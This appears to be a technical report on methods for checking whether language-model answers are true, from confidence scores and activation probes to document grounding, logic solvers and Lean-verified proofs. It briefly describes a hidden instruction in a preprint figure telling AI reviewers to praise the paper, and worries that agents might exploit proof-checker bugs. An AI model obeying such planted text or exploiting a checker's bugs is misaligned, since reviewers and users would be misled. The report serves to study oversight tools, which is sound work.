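Kadavath and colleagues found that the answers their 52-billion-parameter model rated as more than 50% likely to be correct were right much more often than its answers in general. Asking the model to rate an answer without giving it any further context worked poorly, with most scores close to 50%. The scores became more reliable when the prompt included 20 worked examples or several of the model's other answers to the same question. Including the other answers helped much more with short answers than with long ones.

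Models also tend to rate their own answers as more plausible. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) isolated this effect in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by showing six open models identical answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being true, averaged 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply. They suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, which needs no retraining.

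Most of the overconfidence came from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the average gap between P(True) and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for the base version and 32 points for the assistant version in its usual chat format.

A filter can still work when the model is overconfident. If the model added the same amount to every confidence score, the AUC would stay the same, and the operator could raise the threshold by that amount to compensate. The filter needs the model to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and a model that is well calibrated on average may be only slightly more confident in the right ones.

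#### Recent models

Many tests of recent models ask for a stated percentage instead of computing P(True), because companies don't always give outsiders access to token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place or event. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing among four options while always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, but five models scored worse than this guessing baseline.

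Models from July 2026 had even better average calibration. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, but it was only 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong. The largest such gap for any model was 12.4 points. Judging portraits is very different from recalling medical facts, but the result shows that good average calibration can reveal little about whether a single answer is correct.

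Results also vary with the task. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well on one set of questions, but on another the model stated 100% confidence for eleven of twelve facts, whether it was right or wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 finance questions with the evidence scattered across a folder of documents. He concluded that a model "states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong". Those questions tested searching and reasoning as well as knowledge.

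P(True) can't be expected to detect a falsehood that the model has learned as true. The model that recommends daily aspirin to healthy older people would probably also rate that recommendation as true.

### Reading the activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text it processes. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, each list has 4,096 numbers. A truth probe is a small classifier that takes one such list, usually the one for a statement's last token, and estimates whether the statement is true. Researchers train the probe on statements labeled true or false and leave the language model unchanged.

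The simplest probes are linear. They compute a weighted sum of the model's activations and compare it with a threshold. Marks and Tegmark (2023) concluded in *The Geometry of Truth* that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, so such a sum is enough to separate the true ones from the false ones. They based this on visualisations, probes and causal evidence.

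A probe with a high AUC could still be detecting how predictable a statement is rather than whether it is true. Srey and colleagues found that true statements tend to be more predictable than false ones. Activations carry information about predictability, so a probe could use it to separate the two. To rule this out, a test needs true statements that are hard to predict and false ones that are easy to predict.

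#### Altering the wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues asked how well models separate true from false as the wording becomes less familiar. They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their four main datasets were a collection of plain true and false statements called True-False, and question-and-answer pairs from MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. They altered each statement in several ways:

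- adding one to five typing errors
- inserting stray punctuation, as often as every five characters
- negating the statement
- changing the word order to that of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("The risk of a second heart attack, low-dose aspirin reduces")
- translating it into French or Spanish

The researchers used perplexity to measure unfamiliarity. To check this choice, they compared one model's perplexities with how often six-word sequences from the statements appeared in its training text, and found a correlation of −0.69.

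On the unaltered True-False statements, a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True) all had AUCs of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The non-linear probe's starting AUC on the four datasets ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. All these scores fell as the average perplexity rose. They fell at about the same rate on MMLU questions the model had answered correctly in the ordinary multiple-choice test, so a correct answer in the standard format doesn't show that the model can recognise the same fact in another form.

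P(True) fell faster than the probes for Llama 3.1 8B, but not for every model. These are the slopes of AUC against perplexity on True-False, where a more negative number means a faster fall:

| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
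| Gemma-3, 12 billion | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The largest model thus appears to have the most fragile probes, and the Gemma models the most robust. These comparisons are less certain than the overall decline, because a slope also depends on how much the perplexity changed. If altering the text raises a large model's perplexity only slightly, its slope will be steep even if its AUC falls no further than a small model's.

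The results for medicine are discouraging. Of the 57 MMLU subjects, professional medicine had the steepest slope for Llama 3.1 8B, at −2.25, and its AUC started at only 0.77. Clinical knowledge did better, starting at 0.85 with a slope of −0.93. (Professional medicine also had the lowest perplexity of any subject, so the same caution applies.)

Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because translation hardly changed the perplexity but reduced the AUC more than most other alterations did. Some alterations may also have changed the content. A typing error can turn 1914 into 1944, and a check should no longer rate that statement as true. Even so, the results suggest that a probe would be less reliable on D than on A, whereas a probe that ignored style would score them alike.

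#### Why retrain the probe

Earlier studies usually trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another. Haller and colleagues cite a finding by Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) that non-linear probes fail on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. Such a failure could mean that the model's activations don't distinguish true from false negated statements, or that they do so in a way the probe never learned to detect.

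To test whether a probe's failures came from the probe or from the model's activations, Haller and colleagues trained and tested a new probe on each altered version of a dataset. The new probes also did badly on statements with typing errors or odd word order, so the fault there probably lies with the activations. With negation, the new probes did as well as on the original statements, so Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the trained probe rather than to what the model represents.

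This conclusion needs a qualification. Adding "not" makes "Paris is the capital of France" false and "Rome is the capital of France" true. A probe could ignore the "not" and detect only whether the city and country belong together. Retraining it on the negated statements would reverse its output, so it would score just as well on them as on the originals. Without retraining, it would get the negated statements wrong, as Levinstein and Herrmann observed.

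P(True) did worse on negated statements, but this doesn't show that the activations hold better information than the model's verdicts. Unlike a probe, P(True) isn't fitted to a new set of labels, so it can't learn to reverse its verdicts. A fairer test would train one probe on a mixture of plain and negated statements, so that it had to use the "not".

An operator would face both problems at once, because patients and chatbots phrase things in many ways and the operator can't train a new probe for each phrasing.

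### Truth, belief or familiarity

A check might respond to whether a claim is true, whether the model believes it, or whether the wording is familiar. Here, a model "believes" a claim if its answers to different questions on the matter consistently imply that the claim is true.

Self-consistent errors help to separate truth from belief, because they are wrong answers that the model gives every time. Tan and colleagues tried all three checks on them, using four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia:

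| Check | AUC, errors that vary | AUC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe on the same set, plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy in effect measures how settled the model's answer is. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about entropy in general, and adds that a model trained to admit ignorance will say "I don't know" with the same low entropy as when it states a well-known fact.

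The probes did better than a pure measure of belief should. The activations may contain some sign of the error even when the model always makes it, or the probes may have learned which questions are hard. The right and wrong answers in this test belong to different questions, so a probe that rated every answer to an obscure question as doubtful would have scored above 0.5 without distinguishing true answers from false ones.

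Kadavath and colleagues raised the same concern about a classifier they trained to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, it had an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.624 on school maths problems, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to trivia.

Adding activations from a second model helped because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Manrique and colleagues found that when models failed a multiple-choice question on Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. That figure is compatible with the 9.6% because it leaves out every model that answered correctly. A vote among the study's 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although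 at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A second model therefore helps much more with errors specific to one model than with errors many models share, and outdated medical advice is likely to be a shared error.

#### When an answer doesn't match the model's belief

One answer from a model is not always a good guide to its other answers to the same question. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), between 16 and 47% of the wrong answers from nine Qwen and Llama models came after the model had given the correct concept a probability of at least 0.2 at the decisive step. Sampling several answers should work well in these cases. If each of ten answers has a 20% chance of being right, there is an 89% chance that at least one is right, and disagreement among the answers raises their entropy.

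But models can be highly certain of a wrong answer despite having the correct knowledge, as *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed. *HACK* (2025) puts such cases at 9 to 43% of the errors models made despite having that knowledge, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. A check based only on the model's confidence in its output would miss these errors, but one with access to the underlying knowledge could catch them.

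Even when a model gives the same answer in every sample, misleading context can change that answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% after they added misleading context, such as other speakers who agreed on a wrong answer.

One proposed method tests a belief through related facts. Its score multiplies how often the model gets the main question right by the geometric mean of how often it gets the related questions right. If the model always answers the main question correctly and gets two related ones right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is $1 \times \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. When other speakers contradicted Qwen2.5-32B, its accuracy fell by 16.0% on roughly the third of facts with the highest scores and by 25.7% on those with the lowest,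 a real but modest difference.

The score requires known answers, so an operator couldn't apply it directly to new questions, but could look for contradictions among the model's answers. For example, the answer that aspirin raises the risk of a second heart attack is hard to reconcile with answers that aspirin hinders clotting and that clots cause heart attacks.

#### A test that separates the three

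To find out what a check responds to, an experimenter would first use related questions and rewordings to establish what the model believes, and then compare true and false answers to the same question. Two comparisons would be enough, and the three possibilities predict very different AUCs:

| Comparison | If the check reads truth | If it reads belief | If it reads familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
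| True claims the model rejects against false claims it accepts, in the same style | near 1 | near 0 | 0.5 or lower |
| True claims the model accepts, in unfamiliar wording, against false claims it rejects, in familiar wording | near 1 | near 1 | near 0 |

The first comparison could use two answers from the model with outdated medical knowledge, one advising daily aspirin and one advising against starting it. D and B would suit the second comparison. A probe would have to use the same weights and threshold for both, because retraining it on each comparison could reverse its classifications.

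The published experiments test only parts of this. Tan and colleagues compared errors that the model repeats only with correct answers to other questions. Haller and colleagues varied how familiar the statements were, but they altered true and false statements in the same way, so they never compared a familiar falsehood with an unfamiliar truth.

On present evidence, semantic entropy measures how settled a model's answer is, largely regardless of wording. P(True) and truth probes respond to both belief and familiarity. The probes' extra success on repeated errors may come from detecting truth or from detecting how difficult the question is. None of the three is likely to reject outdated advice that a model has learned as fact.

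## Checks against documents, rules and proofs

If a model has learned outdated aspirin advice as fact, a current medical guideline can still expose the mistake. An operator can compare an answer with documents, the rules of a written policy or, in mathematics, the laws of logic. First, a person or, more usually, a language model has to choose the documents, translate the policy or state the theorem. Wording can influence this preparation even when it can't influence the comparison itself.

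### Comparing an answer with documents

The usual method has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
2. A search program retrieves passages that bear on each claim.
3. A language model judges whether each passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures the share of claims in a model-written biography that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58%. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes the same approach with a method called SAFE, in which a model looks up each claim with Google. SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims and cost less than a twentieth as much. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. If that sample was typical, SAFE was wrong on at least 7% of claims, or more than one mistake on average in an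 answer with 20 claims.

Counting only supported claims can hide a dangerous one. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, imagines a clinical tool that reports 95% support for a recommendation. One of its claims is that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug, and the drug's label contradicts it. Koomullil's method therefore records support and contradiction separately.

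#### Answer B

Suppose the health chatbot writes: "Low-dose aspirin makes blood clots less likely. It can cause stomach bleeding. It raises the risk of a second heart attack." The third sentence is answer B with a pronoun. The splitting step replaces "it" with "low-dose aspirin", and a search of a medical library returns three passages. The scores here are invented:

| Passage | Supports B | Contradicts B | Neither |
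|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart attack survivors who took daily low-dose aspirin had fewer further attacks." | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| "Stopping low-dose aspirin raises the risk of a second heart attack." | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| "Low-dose aspirin raises the risk of stomach bleeding." | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Koomullil's rule takes the highest support score and the highest contradiction score, here 0.15 and 0.94, and compares each with a threshold. A claim is "supported" if only its support score reaches its threshold, "contradicted" if only its contradiction score does, "contested" if both do and "unknown" if neither does. With both thresholds at 0.75, B is "contradicted".

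The passage about stopping aspirin contains every word of B in the same order, although it implies the opposite. An inaccurate model might score its support for B at 0.80. B would then be contested, which still counts against it. But if the search had also missed the passage about heart attack survivors, B would be supported.

The check can also handle the other answers from the start of this report correctly. The splitting step can rewrite D, the misspelt version of A, in ordinary English, so its spelling needn't count against it. A medical library contains nothing about C, the tax deadline, so C is unknown and the system can refuse it for lack of support. If the library were the whole web, the system would find support for C. In principle, checking against a medical library releases A and D and stops B and C, which neither the style filter nor the truth filter could do.

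The check can also use the question to interpret the reply. If a patient asks about methotrexate and the chatbot replies "Once a day", the splitting step can turn the reply into "Patients should take methotrexate once a day", which the library contradicts.

#### From claims to a decision

The system still has to decide what to do with the whole answer. Koomullil gives each claim a weight and releases the answer if

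$$W_{\text{supported}} \ge \theta_e \quad \text{and} \quad W_{\text{contradicted}} + W_{\text{contested}} \le \theta_r,$$

where each $W$ is a share of the total weight. With equal weights, B makes up a third of the three-claim answer but only 5% of a 20-claim one. If the operator tolerates 5% contradiction, the longer answer passes. The dilution that weakened the guide model's score can thus come back at this step.

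Zero tolerance would prevent that, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims, as it does with the number of tokens. If each true claim has an independent 1% chance of being flagged as false, the system refuses 18% of 20-claim answers in which every claim is true.

An operator also cannot use the scores of individual claims alone to work out how likely a whole answer is to be correct. If ten claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how often the errors occur together.

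A system can also drop the claims that fail and release the rest. Koomullil proves that a program can find the set of claims with the greatest total weight that meets the operator's conditions. For the aspirin answer, the patient would read the two true sentences. But deleting a claim can make the others misleading. If an answer recommends aspirin but warns people with bleeding disorders not to take it, and the library doesn't cover the warning, the system might release only the recommendation. The operator would need a condition that keeps advice and its exceptions together.

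Koomullil tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require facts from more than one passage. It caught all the planted contradictions and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler check, based on how similar the answer was to the passages, had to wrongly block at least 26.6% to catch them all. This is a good result, but Koomullil had revised the hypotheses over several versions of the experiment. Planted contradictions are also easier to catch than many real errors, because the method needs a passage that contradicts the claim. A false claim about a rare side effect might match nothing in the library.

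#### Errors in splitting and searching

Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. "Most people who have had a heart attack should take aspirin" might become "Most people should take aspirin", and a check against the library would rightly reject a claim the chatbot never made. Leaving out a false claim is worse, because that claim never gets checked. Koomullil's safeguard rejoins the claims, converts the result and the original answer to a standard form, and rejects the split if the two differ. A program can compare the standard forms exactly, but someone still has to judge whether the conversion preserved the meaning.

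Searches can also respond to style. Many search programs convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Ideally, a query's embedding would move when its meaning changed but barely move when only its wording did. Koomullil compared the largest shift from edits that kept the meaning with the largest shift from edits that changed it. Edits that changed the meaning caused the larger shift only 20 to 30% of the time for short queries chosen to be difficult, compared with 98 to 100% for long paragraphs.

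These figures suggest a problem for a method that first splits answers into single claims, because each claim is a short query, and one altered word in it may move the embedding less than a harmless rewording does. Ordinary claims are probably easier than the adversarial queries in that test. Searching with the claim's whole paragraph might help, but it would also retrieve passages about the rest of the paragraph.

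### When the documents are wrong

The check shows that some passage supports a claim, so it is only as reliable as the passage. If the library still holds an old guideline that recommends daily aspirin to healthy older people, that guideline will support the chatbot's outdated advice. If the library also holds the current guideline and the search finds both, the advice will be contested, because the current guideline contradicts it.

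A misleading selection of accurate documents can have the same effect. Suppose one in 20 trials of a useless drug shows a benefit by chance. Among ten trials, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. A search for passages that resemble "this drug works" will tend to put that trial first, and a system that reads only the top few results may miss the others.

Journals retract some unreliable findings, but often only after many people have read them. A study published in May 2025 reported that ChatGPT had large positive effects on students' performance. According to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, the publisher retracted the study over concerns about its reliability, but other work had already cited it hundreds of times.

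Language models pass on such findings. The AI Incident Database describes a test in which the medical researcher Weikuan Gu and his team asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers drew on retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The test was small and used GPT-4o, a model several generations old, but a newer model that compared those answers with the same papers would find that the papers supported them. Looking up each paper in a list of retractions is a better check because it works regardless of how the paper reads, though only after the paper has been retracted.

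An audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023 (reported alongside Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*). A program can check whether a cited paper exists, but someone has to read the paper to know whether it supports the claim.

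A document can also contain instructions for the model that reads it. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found a sentence in a preprint's figure that told AI reviewers to give the paper a good review. The text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph. The same trick might make a model score a passage as support for a claim. A system that searches the open web is exposed to this, while one that uses only a hospital's own guidelines is fairly safe.

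### Comparing an answer with rules

Some answers are right or wrong according to a written policy, such as a chatbot's answers about a shop's refund rules. One way to check them is to translate the policy and the answer into logic and give both to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a set of statements all true or proves that none exist.

Suppose the policy reads: "We refund unused items within 30 days. We exchange sale items but do not refund them." One translation is

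$$\text{refund} \iff \text{unused} \;\wedge\; \text{days} \le 30 \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{sale}.$$

In words, a customer gets a refund if and only if the item is unused, no more than 30 days have passed and the item was not in a sale.

The chatbot tells a customer: "You bought the coat in our sale 12 days ago and haven't worn it, so we'll refund you in full." The translation of the answer records that the coat was in a sale, that 12 days have passed, that the coat is unused and that the customer gets a refund. The solver runs twice, once with the promised refund and once with its opposite:

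- If only the promise is consistent with the policy and the facts, the answer is correct.
- If only the opposite is consistent, the answer is wrong.
- If both are consistent, the policy doesn't settle the matter.

Here only the opposite of the answer is consistent, so the system rejects the answer. More polite or confident wording would not change this result as long as the translation stayed the same.

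The trouble is that ordinary sentences rarely have only one translation:

| Wording | Mistaken translation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "We refund unused items within 30 days" | Such items get a refund, with no rule about other items | The solver can't reject a refund promised on day 45 |
| "within 30 days" | 30 days from the order, when the shop means from delivery | The system refuses a correct answer to a customer whose parcel came late |
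| "We exchange sale items but do not refund them" | Customers can exchange sale items | The system approves the refund for the sale coat |
| "Your coat is as good as new" | The coat is unused | The system approves a refund for a worn coat |

The first three mistakes are in the translation of the policy. The shop makes that translation once, so a person who knows the rules can review it. The last mistake is in the translation of an answer, which must be done anew for each answer. Style matters most here, because a confident description of the coat may lead the translating model to record it as unused, and the solver then reasons correctly from a false premise.

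Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) developed a system of this kind at Amazon Web Services. It reduces such slips by translating an answer several times and checking that the translations are logically equivalent. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, they report soundness above 99%, meaning that the system almost never passed an invalid answer as valid. Passing invalid answers is the right error to minimise when mistakes have serious consequences. But soundness doesn't measure how many correct answers the system fails to confirm, and requiring the translations to agree tends to increase that number. The check also can't catch a misreading that every translation shares.

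Rules can be incomplete even when the translation is perfect. In another of Koomullil's experiments, an AI agent worked with files, and a program checked each proposed action against written conditions before allowing it. The conditions blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil introduced and no legitimate deletions. A list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The third of the unsafe actions that got past the conditions met every one of them. The program's log showed which conditions needed extending, which is an advantage over a score from a language model.

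A health service could write a few rules like these. The rule "For arthritis, patients take methotrexate once a week" would block the fatal answer "Once a day". But rules couldn't cover all of medicine, because someone would have to write one for every fact the chatbot might get wrong.

### Checking a mathematical proof

In mathematics, proofs can be checked against a few axioms instead of a collection of documents. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, regardless of how persuasive the proof sounds. But Lean lets users leave gaps with the keyword "sorry" and add their own axioms, so a careful reader also has Lean list everything a proof assumes.

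These checks now matter a great deal because AI systems write proofs that no person could read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result.

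The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. People found several in 2026, partly because AI models had become good at looking for them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, since different programs are unlikely to share a bug. There are now 36. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and mathematicians used it on the Riemann proof. Breitner hadn't seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem unless someone had asked it to, though some people had worried that this might happen.

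#### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements.

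A sign error is the mathematical counterpart of answer B. Replacing a plus with a minus can make a paper's result false without changing its style, vocabulary or layout. A filter that judged these three papers by how well they read would probably have passed them all.

OpenAI had supplied Lean code for only some of the manuscripts. Around 45% had at least some code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 42% with a complete Lean proof. Xena reports that none of the three withdrawn papers had any Lean code, and thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* also places them in a cluster without Lean proofs.

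This is almost worthless as statistical evidence that Lean works. A single error caused all three withdrawals, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so an error that struck at random would have hit a paper without code more often than not. The better argument is that Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof that needed the wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also quotes his view that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

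#### A correct proof beside a wrong paper

Before Lean can check a paper, someone has to translate it into Lean. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* distinguishes translating the theorem's statement from translating its proof. Either translation can go wrong without causing an error message.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with the proof. Their example is the theorem that

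$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. They wrote a proof with a deliberate mistake, factorising $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ this gives −1, while $p(0)$ is 1. The right factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, in which both factors are indeed non-negative. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write their proof in Lean. It quietly corrected the factorisation and returned a proof that Lean accepted.

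The written proof contains a false factorisation, which the model corrected when translating the proof into Lean, much as a reader corrects a typing error. The Lean proof is sound, so it still shows that the theorem is true. But a reader who took Lean's check as a check of the written proof would accept the false factorisation.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI released it in September 2026 as a paper with Lean code. One step in the paper uses $m+4$ derivatives of one function (measures of how quickly it changes) to limit the first $m$ derivatives of another. The closest step in the Lean code requires $m+5$ derivatives for the same conclusion, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues also found a step where the paper and the code reach different limits by different arguments.

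None of this casts doubt on the theorem in the Lean code, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he believes the code reflects a real solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. People still need to check the paper, because Lean checked a different argument.

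Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Neither this result nor the proof that no guardrail is perfect shows how often mistakes happen in practice.

#### Stating the theorem

A mistake in the statement is more serious, because then Lean verifies the wrong theorem. In the October release, about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, or roughly one in eight, had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem at all, according to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. For example, manuscript 194 proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries.

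OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and the post suggests that some of the translations were unfinished. The presence of Lean code therefore doesn't show that Lean has checked the main theorem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. More than a month after the release, Xena reported that the necessary tests had still not been done systematically.

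Experts can also disagree about whether a statement is the right one. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, which is half of a famous prize problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and were satisfied that it matched. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

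*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. It quotes the official problem description, which says that this form doesn't count unless the proof also establishes certain other properties. Both sides can accept that the Lean proof is correct, so running Lean again won't settle the argument. Someone has to read the official problem and the statement proved in Lean, and decide whether they mean the same thing.

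Names make this harder because people rely on them, though they don't affect what the kernel checks. Suppose someone defines a relation in Lean called "reduces risk" that holds whenever a drug changes the risk in either direction. Lean could then verify a theorem called "aspirin reduces risk" even if B were true. A reader who trusted the name would be misled by a surface feature of the code.

### Proof certificates for ordinary answers

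Lean can't derive the effect of aspirin from axioms, since the evidence comes from trials. In May 2026, Koomullil proposed using Lean instead for the calculations around a language model. In the document check, these include comparing the scores with the thresholds, adding up the weights and deciding whether to release the answer. Each answer would carry a certificate listing the claims, passages, scores and thresholds, and a proof that the system followed its own rule. Anyone with Lean could check the certificate in under a second, without access to the language model.

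This is useful in a hospital or a court, where people may later need to know why a system released an answer. It also removes a class of mistakes, such as a program that ignores a contradiction. But a certificate only guarantees that the rule holds for the scores it was given. Koomullil is clear about this and lists five assumptions that no proof can remove:

- The claims together assert what the original answer asserted.
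- The model that compares claims with passages scores every pair correctly.
- The edits used to test the search keep or change the meaning as labelled.
- The confidence assigned to each step of a chain of reasoning is no higher than the step deserves.
- Repeated answers from a model are statistically independent.

Engineers can influence how independent the samples are by controlling how the system draws them. The other four assumptions depend on a model or a person reading text correctly. Koomullil wants operators to test each of them regularly, for example by comparing the entailment model with expert judgements every month. He஠considers a system without this evidence impossible to audit, even if all its certificates pass.

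Suppose the search misses the passage about heart attack survivors, and the model gives "Stopping low-dose aspirin raises the risk of a second heart attack" a score of 0.80 for supporting B. If B is the whole answer, its certificate is valid. Lean has verified that 0.80 is above the threshold of 0.75, that the only claim therefore counts as supported, and that the system may release the answer. An auditor could find the mistake by reading one sentence in the certificate, but by then the patient would already have the answer.

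## Combining a truth check with a domain certificate

An operator can add a truth check to VALID by releasing a candidate answer only if it passes both tests. VALID would stop C, the answer about the tax deadline, and a good truth check would stop B, the claim that aspirin raises the risk of a second heart attack. The combined filter rejects every answer that VALID rejects, so it still rejects D, the misspelt but correct answer, if VALID does.

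### What the certificate still proves

The proof by Emde and colleagues covers VALID alone. The extension below isn't in their paper, but it needs only one more factor.

Fix a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with $N$ tokens, and let $c$ be the probability that the truth check passes $y$ after that prompt. If the check always gives the same verdict, $c$ is 0 or 1. If it samples further answers, as semantic entropy does, $c$ can lie in between. When VALID's ratio test rejects $y$, the user never receives it, as before. When the ratio test accepts $y$, the language model $L$ still has to write it on one of the $T$ attempts, and the check has to pass it, so

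$$M(y|x) \le c \cdot T \cdot L(y|x) \le c \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

Since $c$ is at most 1, the old limit $2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$ still holds however bad the check is. An attacker with full control of the check could make it pass everything, and the system would then be the same as plain VALID.

If the check rejects $y$ after every prompt, $c$ is always 0 and the system never releases $y$. VALID alone can't ensure this, because the guide model gives every text some probability. But the zero applies only to the exact wording of $y$, and the check might pass a differently worded answer, such as "Low-dose aspirin makes a second heart attack more likely."

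If the check wrongly passes a false answer, only the old limit on that answer's probability applies, and it is weak. In the ten-token example, the limit for B is about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ at $k = 2$ with one attempt. At $k = 5.35$, which best separated medical from off-topic answers in the original experiment, the formula gives about 600, which limits nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

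Retrying adds a complication. Emde and colleagues show that an answer which passes has the probability

$$M(y|x) = L(y|x) \cdot \frac{1-\phi^T}{1-\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is the chance that the filter rejects any one attempt. A truth check raises $\phi$, and with more than one attempt this makes the answers that pass *more* likely. Suppose a prompt makes nine in ten of $L$'s candidates falsehoods that the check catches, and the tenth a falsehood that it misses. With one attempt, the user receives a falsehood 10% of the time. With five attempts, the figure is 41%, because the system keeps drawing until something gets through. The multiplier (4.1 here) can't exceed $T$, which is already in the limit, so the certificate still holds.

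### Whether the check should read the question

If a check reads only the answer, no prompt can change its verdict. An operator who finds that such a check always rejects B has shown that no user will ever receive those exact words. However, the check must give the same verdict on "Once a day" whether the patient asked about aspirin or methotrexate.

A check that also reads the question can tell the two cases apart. VALID's limit still holds because the guide doesn't see the prompt. But the prompt can now influence the check's verdict, so even if the check rejects B after a thousand different prompts, it could accept B after the next one. For example, a user might claim to be a senior clinician. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, that made models more willing to accept false medical claims.

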